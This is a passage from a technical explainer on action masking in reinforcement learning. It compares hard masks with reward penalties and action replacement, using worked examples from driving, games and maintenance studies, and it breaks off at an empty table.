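*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) forces an action in this way. Once the simulated car starts a lane change, the program removes every other action until the change is complete, so the agent cannot abandon it halfway.

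In the third problem that Stappert and colleagues studied, masks force the agent to take actions known to be optimal. Cars reach a paint shop in a random order of colours, and the aim is to change colour as rarely as possible. The agent can store the next car in one of several buffer lanes or send the front car of a lane to be painted. If a front car has the current colour, sending it is provably optimal, so one mask allows only sending such a car. Otherwise that mask allows everything. When the next arriving car has the current colour and a lane is empty, another mask forces the agent to store the car there, so that it can leave at the next step.

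Such masks carry less risk than a heuristic because the best attainable return cannot fall as long as every state keeps at least one optimal action. Stappert and colleagues also forced the policy to store a car directly behind one of the same colour, a move they could not prove optimal.

The tests used sequences of 100 cars with 5, 10 or 15 colours. With all the masks in place, the agent made about half as many colour changes as an unmasked agent when the buffer had eight lanes of eight places, but almost the same number when it had two lanes of two. Part of the gain came from removing invalid moves, such as sending a car from an empty lane. In one test, an agent with no mask needed 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, while an agent with only the invalid moves masked had a positive reward from the first episode. Adding the other masks generally reduced colour changes further.

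### Combining several rules

Combining masks by allowing only the actions they all allow works for rules that each forbid a few actions, but it can fail for rules that force actions. In the paint shop, if one mask allows only sending a car and another allows only storing one, no action is left. Stappert and colleagues therefore rank their forcing masks. The program applies the highest-ranked mask that forbids at least one action, ignores those below it, and then removes any invalid moves.

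Even with a ranking, an unusual state can leave the agent without a move. The published formulas use 0 for both an empty buffer place and the absence of an arriving car. When no more cars are due, the formula for storing a car behind one of its own colour therefore matches the missing car with an empty place and allows only storing. The mask on invalid moves forbids storing because there is no car to store. If no front car has the current colour and some lane has two free places, the combined mask allows nothing. The actual program may handle this case separately, but designers should look for this kind of error whenever masks interact.

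### Rules that depend on history

Some rules depend on earlier events as well as the current state. For example, a designer might forbid gambling for three turns after a loss. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal language for such rules. Each action has a formula about the past, and the mask allows the action only when its formula is true.

The formulas combine simple conditions with "and", "or", "not" and two operators that refer to time. "Yesterday" means a condition was true at the previous step. "Since" means one condition was true at some point and another has been true ever since.

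One of their examples is a boat that should sail clockwise around a small track with four checkpoints, one on each side. The boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it enters a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. It can therefore earn a net point every two steps by moving back and forth over one checkpoint without ever completing a lap. The rule for moving west is:

*The boat has crossed the south or east checkpoint, and has not crossed the north or west checkpoint since.*

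The boat can move west only if its most recent checkpoint was south or east. Similar rules cover the other three directions. The rules need a starting value for the most recent checkpoint, because otherwise all four conditions would be false before the boat reached its first checkpoint, and it could not move.

Varricchione and colleagues measured performance as the number of clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise moves, with a maximum of 100. Over ten training runs of 200,000 steps each, the median agent with the mask learned to sail laps correctly. The median agent without it scored 0 because it had learned to move back and forth. The reward was the same in both cases, so a mask can block an unwanted way of earning reward without a change to the reward itself.

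To check whether a formula is true at each step, the program needs only the current conditions and whether each part of the formula was true at the previous step, so it does not have to store the whole history. The work per step depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the episode has lasted.

These stored true-or-false values should be part of the policy's input. Otherwise the agent could receive the same input in two situations where the rule allows different actions, and it could not plan for the difference. Including them also makes the mask a function of the state again, so the proof that the masked policy gradient is valid still applies.

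Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent with this extended input never breaks the rule, during or after training, and that the best policy it can learn is the best policy that obeys the rule. The proof does not guarantee that a particular neural network will find that policy. It assumes that the program observes the conditions correctly and that at least one action is always available.

### Why a rule must look further than one step

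Even when every step obeys the rule, the agent can reach a state where no action is allowed. Varricchione and colleagues give another example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never be completely full or empty. When the inlet valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

Suppose the designer forbids any action that could raise the level above 99 litres within the next second. At 97 litres, the agent is allowed to open the valve, and a second later the tank may hold 99 litres. The rule now forbids keeping the valve open, because that could raise the level to 101. Closing the valve would break the three-second requirement, so the agent has no allowed action left even though it has obeyed the rule throughout.

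The remedy is to allow an action only if at least one allowed action will remain in every state that could follow. With $A(s)$ for the allowed set, the condition is

$$a \in A(s) \text{ only if every possible next state } s' \text{ obeys the rule and } A(s') \neq \emptyset$$

When there are few states, a program can calculate these sets in advance. It starts with the actions that the one-step rule allows and deletes any that could lead to a state with no allowed actions. Each deletion may empty another set, so the program repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state ends up with no allowed actions, no policy is guaranteed to obey the rule.

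Once open, the tank's valve stays open for three seconds, during which the level may rise by 6 litres, so the agent should open it only at 93 litres or below. Up to 3 litres may flow out during the three seconds after the valve closes, so the agent should close it only at 4 litres or above. The published rules use these same thresholds.

However, the thresholds should apply only when the valve changes position. The published formula for "open" applies the 93-litre limit even when the valve is already open. If the only actions are open and close, an agent may open the valve at 93 litres and have both actions forbidden a second later, when the tank holds 95. If the agent can also leave the valve alone, that third action needs its own rule to stop the agent from leaving the valve open until the tank overflows.

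*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes the remedy in its definition of a safe action, so, by induction, an agent that starts in a safe state can stay safe until the episode ends. However, the program needs a model of what could happen next. The model can be simpler than the real system, but it must include everything relevant that the real system could do. The agent can reach a dead end if the model omits a possible event, and the mask forbids harmless actions if the model includes impossible ones.

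Not every rule needs this calculation. In the stock-ordering problem, an order within the band never takes stock plus outstanding orders more than 10 units above the target. An order of zero is then always within the band, so the allowed set never becomes empty. But it can be empty at the start if there is too much stock. With a target of 25 and 40 units in stock, the recommendation is −15, and even an order of zero lies outside the band.

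### Choosing a fallback action

Even a rule that looks ahead needs a fallback action, since the model may be wrong or the agent may start in a bad position. A good fallback is always available and does not lead to a worse violation. In the running example, it could be hold. When the program uses the fallback, it chooses the agent's action instead of restricting the agent's choice.

Doing nothing is not always a good fallback, because a car that keeps its speed may hit the car in front. Krasowski and colleagues therefore fall back on a cruise control that stays in the lane and keeps a safe distance, even beyond the few seconds the program can predict.

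### Lane changes and predicted risk

Changing lanes is legal and often useful, but whether it is safe depends on where the other vehicles will be a few seconds later. A mask on lane changes therefore starts from a prediction of those positions, and the designer has to decide how cautious the prediction should be.

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, use a simple prediction for a simulated truck on a three-lane motorway. The agent has eight actions, of which two are lane changes and six control speed and following distance. The mask assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed. For a vehicle ahead, it allows the lane change only if

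$$d - (v_{\text{truck}} - v_{\text{ahead}})\,t \ge d_{\min}$$

where $d$ is the current distance, $t$ is the time until the relevant point in the manoeuvre, and $d_{\min}$ is the required gap, which grows with the truck's speed and with how fast it is closing in. A lane change takes 4 seconds. If the next vehicle in the new lane is 60 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the predicted distance at the end is 60 − 5 × 4 = 40 metres, and the mask allows the change only if 40 metres is enough.

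The program checks the vehicle ahead in the old lane until the truck has left that lane. In the new lane, it checks the vehicles ahead and behind when the truck enters, and the vehicle ahead again when the manoeuvre ends. All distances run from front bumper to front bumper, so the required gap has to include the length of the vehicle in front. When the program checks the vehicle behind, the vehicle in front is the truck, so the gap has to include the truck's whole length.

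This mask always leaves the agent at least one action because it does not apply to the six speed and distance actions. But these actions can also end in a collision, and only a 1,000-euro penalty in the reward discourages that. When Pathare and colleagues removed the mask, training produced fewer collision-free policies among the best trade-offs between energy cost and driver cost.

Krasowski and colleagues are much more cautious. Their program calculates every area that the surrounding vehicles could reach, given their physical limits and the traffic rules. It allows a manoeuvre only if it can find a path that avoids all these areas and ends in a state from which the car could still brake safely. This final check, like the remedy for the water tank, keeps the system out of states with no safe way to continue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*,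 by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, applies a similar idea to intersections.

The 2020 system learned from recorded traffic on German motorways. Its agents had to reach a target position. The team trained them with two types of neural network, one of which had a memory of earlier states. The table gives the results on test scenarios for agents that had the same setting in training and testing.

| Network | Mask | Caused a collision | Reached the target |
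|---|---|---|---|
| without memory | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| without memory | yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| with memory | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| with memory | yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The mask prevented every collision that the agent would have caused, but the agent reached its target less often. The results exclude collisions caused by other vehicles, such as rear-end collisions, because the recorded traffic cannot react to the agent. Each training step took about 49 times as long with the mask because the program had to check every manoeuvre, not just the chosen one. The masked agents needed a third as many steps, so their training took about 16 times as long overall.

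Less cautious predictions take less time to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also masks actions that a prediction marks as unsafe, but it can assume constant speeds or consider only the most probable action of each vehicle. These shortcuts make the prediction less certain, as another driver may do something less probable.

A rule can also use a risk score. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds up the predicted risk along the path of a lane change and, if the total is too high, discards the manoeuvre before the car carries it out. The score varies by degree, but the rule must either allow or forbid the lane change, so the designer has to choose a cut-off, as with low reserves.

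The football mask, like the driving masks, excludes valid actions, so it is an exception to the claim by Stappert and colleagues that earlier masks excluded only invalid ones. Masking valid actions goes back at least to *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018), whose method *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes as action masking.

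### Learning when a condition holds

All the rules so far assume that a program can read facts such as reserves, water level or distance directly from the state, which it can't do if the state is a camera image. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) address this by writing the rules by hand and training a separate network to recognise when each rule's conditions hold.

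One test uses a small Sudoku puzzle made from images of handwritten digits. The rule for writing a 1 in a cell is that no other cell in the same row or column contains a 1. The network estimates which digit each cell contains, and a logical structure excludes impossible readings, such as two digits in one cell. The program takes the most probable reading of the whole image, checks the rule for each action and masks the actions that fail.

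The network needs no labels for the digits. It learns only from whether each move led to a violation, and the logical structure lets it generalize from that signal. In one experiment with a single bad move as training data, the method lowered the probabilities of four related actions, while an agent trained with a penalty for violations lowered only the probability of the move in the training data.

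On the 5 × 5 image puzzle, 2.5% of episodes contained a violation at the end of training, compared with 100% for ordinary PPO. Across 16 tasks, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. The rate was higher early in training, when the network could not yet identify the state reliably. If the network infers the wrong state from the image, the mask excludes the wrong actions. A hard mask with learned conditions therefore can't guarantee that the policy follows the rule, which is the usual reason for using one.

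The method also needs a way to detect violations during training. For a designer's rule, the environment won't provide this signal, so the designer has to label examples or write an automatic detector. The agent has to commit some violations before the network can learn to prevent them, so the method can't be used where even one violation is unacceptable.

### What a mask cannot express

A mask removes actions one step at a time, which makes some rules impossible to write.

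A mask cannot require an outcome. To make the agent offer a trade by the tenth turn, a designer can mask every other action on that turn, but no mask can make another player accept. With a reliable model, a mask can remove actions that would make the desired outcome impossible, but the agent may still fail to achieve it. The driving agents, for example, avoided every collision but often missed their target.

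A mask also cannot enforce a limit on an average. For example, a designer might accept that gambling ruins the player in 2% of games. Han and colleagues describe methods for this kind of limit, which maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. A mask has to allow or forbid each gamble separately, and no single gamble breaks a 2% average. The designer could instead allow at most three gambles per game and have the program count them, much as the air-conditioning problem allows three switch-offs per day. But a fixed limit would block some gambles that the average permits, and the rate of ruin would still depend on how risky the allowed gambles were.

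Finally, a mask can only enforce a condition that its program can detect. The program may have information that the policy lacks. Varricchione and colleagues describe a robot that serves drinks at a party and cannot tell children from adults, while the mask has this information and stops the robot from serving children alcohol. Without a sensor or record of the guests' ages, the designer would have to use a substitute such as height, and the mask would then block alcohol for some adults and allow it for some children. The football rule had a similar weakness. The game has a single action for shooting, so a mask based only on the player's position could not distinguish a hopeless shot from a useful clearance.

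## Masking compared with a penalty in the reward

A designer can leave an action available but subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent takes it. How often the agent then takes the action depends on how the penalty compares with the reward the action otherwise leads to.

### A one-step choice

Suppose an agent makes a single decision between a safe action that pays 1.0 and a risky action that pays 1.6. The designer does not want the risky action and puts a penalty $c$ on it, so its net payoff is $1.6 - c$. The policy divides the net payoffs by 0.1 and applies softmax. This divisor is the temperature, and a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the better action. In a one-step problem, this is exactly the best policy for an agent that also earns an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. The probability of the risky action is

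$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.6 - c)/0.1}}$$

| Penalty $c$ | Probability of the risky action | Breaches in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 998 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 731 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 2 | 0.00008% | 0.0008 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the risky action still yields 0.1 more reward than the safe one, so the agent usually takes it. With a penalty of 1, the safe action is clearly better, but the agent still breaks the rule about 18 times in 1,000 decisions and has a 16% chance of making 100 decisions without breaking it. A mask gives the risky action a probability of zero whatever the rewards are.

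To bring the probability of a breach down to a chosen level $\varepsilon$, the designer needs

$$c = 0.6 + 0.1 \ln \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The required penalty is 1.29 for one breach in 1,000 decisions and 1.98 for one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction in breaches adds only 0.23 to the penalty, so a penalty can make breaches very rare if the designer knows the rewards. The difficulty is that the required penalty depends on the risky action's advantage, which is 0.6 here but may be larger in other states. If the action's reward were 2.6 in some other state, a penalty of 1 would leave its probability there at 99.8%.

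### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty above 0.6 is enough for an agent that always takes the action with the higher net payoff. Over many steps, the gain from a breach is harder to work out, because it includes everything the agent earns afterwards. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the agent can always obey the rule, a breach can gain at most $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1 - \gamma)$, so any larger penalty makes obedience optimal. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the largest reward. Most rules need a much smaller penalty, but the designer may not know what size is enough.

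The required penalty can be far larger if it applies to a bad outcome, such as ruin, instead of the action that leads to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that can never leave an unsafe state once it enters one, and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step there. An optimal policy always avoids such states if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

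where $H$ is the greatest number of steps that can pass between the choice that makes failure unavoidable and the failure itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of 100 steps, $C$ must exceed 1.73 if the discount factor is 0.99. If the discount factor is 0.9, it must exceed about 37,600, because the agent gives almost no weight to anything 100 steps away.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal policy safe, and also the best of all the safe policies. The proof applies to systems without randomness in which failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. In theory, a designer could therefore pick a very large penalty without knowing the exact threshold.

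Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration or numerical problems in practice, so the smallest sufficient one is preferable. One such problem arises in PPO, which uses each action's advantage, the amount by which its return exceeds the policy's average return in that state. Many implementations, including the one Huang and Ontañón used, divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch of 2,048 steps contains one breach with a penalty of 1,000, and all the other advantages are around 1 or less. Even ignoring its effect on earlier steps, the breach raises the standard deviation to about 22. A difference of 0.6 between two allowed actions then shrinks to 0.027, and the agent learns little from that batch about which of them is better.

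If outcomes are partly random, even the safest policy may sometimes reach an unsafe state. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore derives the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching one. It also gives an algorithm that estimates this penalty during training, so the designer does not have to guess it.

Penalties are poorly suited to holding breaches at a chosen rate, and masks cannot do it either. In the one-step choice, a penalty of 0.6 makes both actions worth 1.0, so every mixture of the two is equally good. With any other penalty, the best policy always takes the same action. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in which the best policy within a risk limit takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes every other percentage optimal, including 100%. The entropy bonus in the one-step choice does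 produce intermediate rates, but the designer can aim for a particular rate only by knowing the payoffs exactly.

### Masking and penalties in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties for invalid actions in μRTS, the strategy game in which the agent must first select a cell containing one of its units. The agent had 200 steps to harvest resources, and earned 1 point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker delivered it to the base. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four runs per setting. The penalty for each invalid action was 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point.

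The mask covered only the unit to command and the unit to attack, two of the eight parts of an action, so a masked agent could still give a unit an impossible order. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes.

| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
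| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10 × 10 map, penalised agents took between 1.57% of training with a penalty of 0.01 and 3.43% with a penalty of 1. (The paper's text attributes the 3.43% to the smaller penalty, but its table of results does not.)

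The penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid units. On the 24 × 24 map, agents selected an invalid unit almost 198 times per episode without a penalty and almost never with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1, but the penalized agents still earned almost no reward. An agent can avoid penalties by selecting a valid unit and ordering it to do nothing, which is probably what these agents learned. At the start of training, an agent on this map that selects cells at random and loses 1 point per mistake loses about 199 points per episode, while the whole task is worth about 40. Avoiding mistakes is therefore the first improvement it finds, and it may stop exploring before it discovers how to harvest.

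These results probably overstate the advantage of masking for a scripted rule. On the 24 × 24 map, 574 of the 576 cells were usually invalid choices, whereas a scripted rule may forbid only one action in four. On the smallest map, the 0.01 penalty eventually matched the mask, although it took 14% of training to solve the task, compared with 9% for the mask. But even there, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 1 reduced the return from 40 to 0.

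### How discouragement spreads between states

In the corridor example described earlier, unmasked training suppresses an action before the agent reaches the one state that requires it, even without an explicit penalty. The theorem that Zabounidis and colleagues prove about this effect concerns a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features, so the logit of action $a$ is $\phi(s) \cdot w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of state $s$, and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the action. On average, one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the action's logit in an unvisited state $s^*$ by

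$$\Delta l_a(s^*) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \phi(s^*) \cdot \phi(s)\right]$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage and the average runs over visited states. The theorem considers an action that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in $s^*$, and it has two conditions:

- **Dominance.** In every visited state, the invalid action has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
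- **Alignment.** The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, so that lowering the action's logit there also lowers it in $s^*$.

If all $n$ actions start with equal probability and $K_T$ is the total fall in the action's logit over $T$ steps, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the logits in a state sum to zero, so the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. The numerator shrinks to $e^{-K_T}$ times its starting value. With 43 actions, the initial probability is 0.023, and a total fall of 5 in the logit brings it below 0.00016.

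An entropy bonus keeps an action's probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be too small to be useful. The minimum is $e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

The dominance condition is too weak for the proof. Policy gradients depend on how an action's return compares with the policy's average, but the condition only requires an invalid action to be worse than the best valid one. Suppose that, in some state, an invalid action does nothing and returns 0, one valid action returns 1, and another leads into lava and returns −10. If the three are equally likely, the average return is −3, so the invalid action is better than average and training makes it more probable. The error comes from a reversed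 inequality in a supporting lemma. The theorem does hold if the invalid action is worse than the policy's current average in every visited state.

The experiments show the predicted fall. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, invalid actions have no effect and carry no penalty. Without a mask, the probability of descending a staircase when standing on one fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a game of corridors and doors, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

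However, the unmasked agents mostly recovered. After a billion steps in Craftax, masked agents with three types of neural network reached returns of 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6, compared with 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 for unmasked agents. In a simpler version of the game, the differences were smaller, and in one case the unmasked agent did slightly better. In these games, suppression seems mainly to have slowed the agents' training.

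### What carries over to forbidden actions

The dominance condition can fail for a forbidden action, because that action may have the highest return of those available. Zabounidis and colleagues masked one legal move, walking into lava, but that move is fatal and so never worth taking.

Unmasked training makes a profitable gamble more probable. A penalty makes the gamble less probable only if it outweighs the gain. That decrease then spreads to other states, including those with ample reserves, where the designer is willing to let the agent gamble.

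Suppose the agent has so far visited only states with low reserves, both actions start with a probability of 50%, and the step size is 1. Suppose also that any change to a logit in those states changes the same logit in states with ample reserves by 0.8 times as much. The table shows the size of the effect, using the payoffs from the one-step choice, as the probability of the risky action after one average update.

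| Method | Low reserves (forbidden) | Ample reserves (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 57.4% | 56.0% |
| penalty of 0.5 | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| penalty of 1 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| penalty of 5 | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| mask | 0% | 50.0% |

The penalty of 5 quickly discourages gambling where the rule applies, but it discourages gambling nearly as strongly where the rule does not apply. When reserves are low, the mask leaves only the safe action, so the gradient there is zero and does not change the policy in other states. In a full game, the agent would later visit states with ample reserves and learn that gambling is worthwhile there, so the penalty would probably delay good play more than prevent it. The delay would be longest in situations the agent seldom reaches.

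The update formula also helps explain why penalties rarely eliminate breaches. The average change in an action's logit is proportional to the action's current probability, so the penalty lowers a forbidden action's logit more slowly as the action becomes rare. If the action's probability is one in a million, only about one in 490 batches of 2,048 steps contains a breach. Between breaches, updates from other states can raise the action's probability again through the shared parameters.

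### Bearings that are cheaper to lose

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares penalties with a mask on a legal action in a simulation of maintaining six machine bearings. At each step, the agent can send the only repair crew to one bearing or do nothing. A working bearing costs 1 per step to run, a service costs 25 and makes the bearing as good as new, and each failure carries a penalty of between 100 and 10,000. A failed bearing stays out of service for the rest of the 8,000-step episode.

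The mask blocks the "do nothing" action whenever a working bearing has less than a quarter of its life left. Lee and colleagues applied it in both training and testing. They also trained agents with ten times the original failure penalty, then tested them with the original penalty. The table gives the average number of failures per episode for PPO agents, with the average total cost in brackets.

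| Penalty per failure | Penalty only | Ten times the penalty in training | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 (15,918) | 5.1 (20,710) | 2.0 (56,810) |
| 500 | 3.4 (32,973) | 4.1 (30,087) | 2.2 (56,979) |
| 1,000 | 5.1 (25,330) | 3.9 (28,033) | 2.3 (54,924) |
| 5,000 | 2.6 (47,427) | 2.2 (47,048) | 0.0 (58,846) |
| 10,000 | 1.2 (54,780) | 1.5 (55,429) | 1.1 (73,921) |

Larger penalties reduced failures, but not steadily, and multiplying the penalty by ten in training made little difference. The mask more than halved failures at the lowest penalty but more than tripled the cost. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which often differed widely, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

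Failures were hard to discourage partly because a failed bearing no longer costs anything to run. Without maintenance, the six bearings run for a combined 7,534 steps before they fail, so never servicing them costs 7,534 plus six penalties, or 37,534 with a penalty of 5,000. The schedule from a search algorithm that planned ahead and allowed no failures cost 49,176. Letting all the bearings fail was therefore cheaper than this schedule at every penalty up to 5,000, and the agents trained with deep Q-learning let them all fail.

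With a penalty of 10,000, the schedule without failures was the cheaper of the two, but the Q-learning agents still lost 5.7 bearings on average. Lee and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes a failure several hundred steps away count for very little. Discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent could wait and service a bearing just before it fails, when the penalty is no longer distant. The service costs 25 and running the bearing afterwards costs only about 100 after discounting, far less than the penalty. The agents therefore had not found the best policy even for the discounted reward they trained on.

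Bearings still failed even though the masked agents never broke the mask's rule. The rule requires the agent to service a bearing but doesn't specify which one, so the crew can work on a healthy bearing while a worn one fails. Even in the one setting in the table without failures, the total cost implies about 450 services per episode, compared with 49 for the search algorithm. A better rule would let the crew service only worn bearings. Unlike the penalty, which applied to the outcome the designer cared about, the mask applied to one action that can contribute to that outcome.

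### Prices and priorities

A penalty reduces the reward for breaking a rule, but a large enough reward can always outweigh it. Reboul and colleagues describe penalties for invalid actions as a form of Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. Their objection to mixing permission with a noisy reward also applies here, since an agent that records whether an action is allowed separately from its reward never has to repeat a known violation. In the setting they study, a linear formula with $d$ unknown coefficients determines whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals the formula's exact value, so such an agent makes at most $d$ mistakes.

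The infinite penalty considered in *VAM* would remove the trade-off but rule out training, because a single breach would make the average return negative infinity and the update meaningless. A mask instead sets the forbidden action's logit to negative infinity, so the agent never takes that action and the return stays finite.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026), Balogh studies the more general problem of how to give permission priority over value. The paper uses a simulated agent that should help others even when its own task offers more reward. The agent adjusts its value for each action according to whether the action is permitted, then takes the action with the highest adjusted value. Balogh proves that the agent always chooses a permitted action if and only if every adjusted value a forbidden action can have is lower than every adjusted value the best permitted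 action can have.

A fixed penalty fails this test if values can be arbitrarily large. In one of Balogh's examples, helping gives a reward of 3, and the agent prefers harm as soon as the reward for its own task exceeds 3 plus the penalty. Multiplying the value of a forbidden action by a small fraction also fails. With a factor of 0.01, a single reward above 3,391 makes the agent prefer harm.

If all values lie between $-M$ and $M$, a penalty must exceed $2M$ to work in every case, since a forbidden action might be worth $M$ when the best permitted action is worth $-M$. In the one-step choice, a penalty just above 0.6 is enough for the actual payoffs of 1.0 and 1.6. A designer who knew only that payoffs lie between −1.6 and 1.6 would need a penalty above 3.2.

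If values have no limit and the adjustment leaves those of permitted actions unchanged, it must set the value of a forbidden action to negative infinity, as a hard mask does. Balogh also shows that the mask is the mildest adjustment that guarantees a permitted choice and never raises a value. Any other such adjustment gives every action the same value as the mask does or a lower one.

Finite adjusted values can also rank every permitted action above every forbidden one if the adjustment compresses the original values. Balogh uses $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A permitted action worth $t$ gets the adjusted value $1 + \sigma(t)$, and a forbidden one gets $\sigma(t)$. The order within each group stays the same. In the one-step choice, the safe action gets 1.731 and the risky one gets 0.832.

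This guarantee holds only for an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action. As Balogh notes, softmax probabilities can differ even when the ranking is the same. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax still gives the risky action a probability of about 1 in 8,000. If the safe action were worth −10 and the risky one 10, the adjusted values would be 1.00005 and 0.99995, and the agent would take the risky action almost half the time. A policy that samples its actions therefore needs the negative infinity even if all its values are finite.

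A lexicographic objective also sets priorities, but over whole episodes instead of single choices. It ranks several goals and uses a lower goal only to choose among policies that are equally good on the higher ones. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that maximise one reward first and then a second without reducing the first. They prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense, and use the algorithms to impose safety constraints. The agent still learns to meet the first goal from experience, so it can break the rule during training.

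Lexicographic objectives can be more extreme than a mask. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that an agent with such an objective prefers even an infinitesimal gain in its first goal to a large gain in its second. If the first goal is to avoid ruin, the agent will give up any amount of winnings to lower the probability of ruin from 0.2% to 0.1%. A mask that forbids gambling when reserves are low still lets the agent accept a small risk for a large gain when reserves are ample.

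### When a penalty is the better choice

A practical advantage of penalties is that the program only needs to evaluate the rule during training. A simulator may have information that is unavailable or too slow to compute in real use, such as whether a design would fail an expensive test. The program can penalise breaches in the simulator and then run the trained policy without checking the rule. In the μRTS experiment, by contrast, agents trained with a mask did worse without it.

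Penalties also do not require a model of what could happen next. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the main advantage of methods that leave the agent free to explore, and recommends such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which training with penalties produced policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a specialised algorithm for constrained learning. But good results in training do not guarantee that a policy will obey the rule in unfamiliar states.

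Penalties allow exceptions that the designer did not foresee. Suppose an agent with low reserves will lose on the next turn unless a gamble succeeds. A mask that forbids gambling with low reserves blocks the only move that could save it, unless the designer wrote in an exception. With a moderate penalty, the agent can learn to gamble in this situation. But it can also learn to gamble wherever the expected reward outweighs the penalty, including in cases where the designer would object. A penalty therefore suits a rule when the designer can say roughly how much reward would justify breaking it.

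An agent trained with a penalty also learns the consequences of the unwanted action, because it sometimes takes it. A masked agent never learns what gambling with low reserves leads to, so it has no experience of this if the designer later relaxes the rule. If the penalty is on ruin itself, the agent can also learn to avoid other actions that lead to ruin, such as an advance that leaves it exposed, without the designer having to list them.

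A designer can also use both methods, as in the truck simulation, where a penalty covered the collisions that the mask did not.

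## Masking compared with replacing or correcting the chosen action

A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A program can instead let the policy choose freely and check the choice before it reaches the environment. If the rule forbids the chosen action, the program can substitute an allowed one (action replacement) or move to the nearest allowed one (action projection). Both methods are as strict as a hard mask, because no forbidden action reaches the environment. The three methods differ in which allowed actions the agent takes.

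### How each method changes the actions tried

With replacement, the action sent to the environment is

$$a' = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the raw policy's choice, $A(s)$ is the allowed set and $\psi(s)$ is the substitute. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the substitute is usually either a random draw from the allowed set or a fallback action, like the cruise control in the lane-changing system described earlier.

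With projection, the action is

$$a' = \arg\min_{b \in A(s)} d(a, b)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two actions. An allowed action is at distance zero from itself, so it stays as it is. Projection suits quantities, such as the size of an order. It doesn't suit the running example, because nothing makes gambling closer to trading than to holding.

The table applies the other methods to the running example, in which the rule forbids gamble.

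| Action | Raw policy | Mask | Random replacement | Fallback to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
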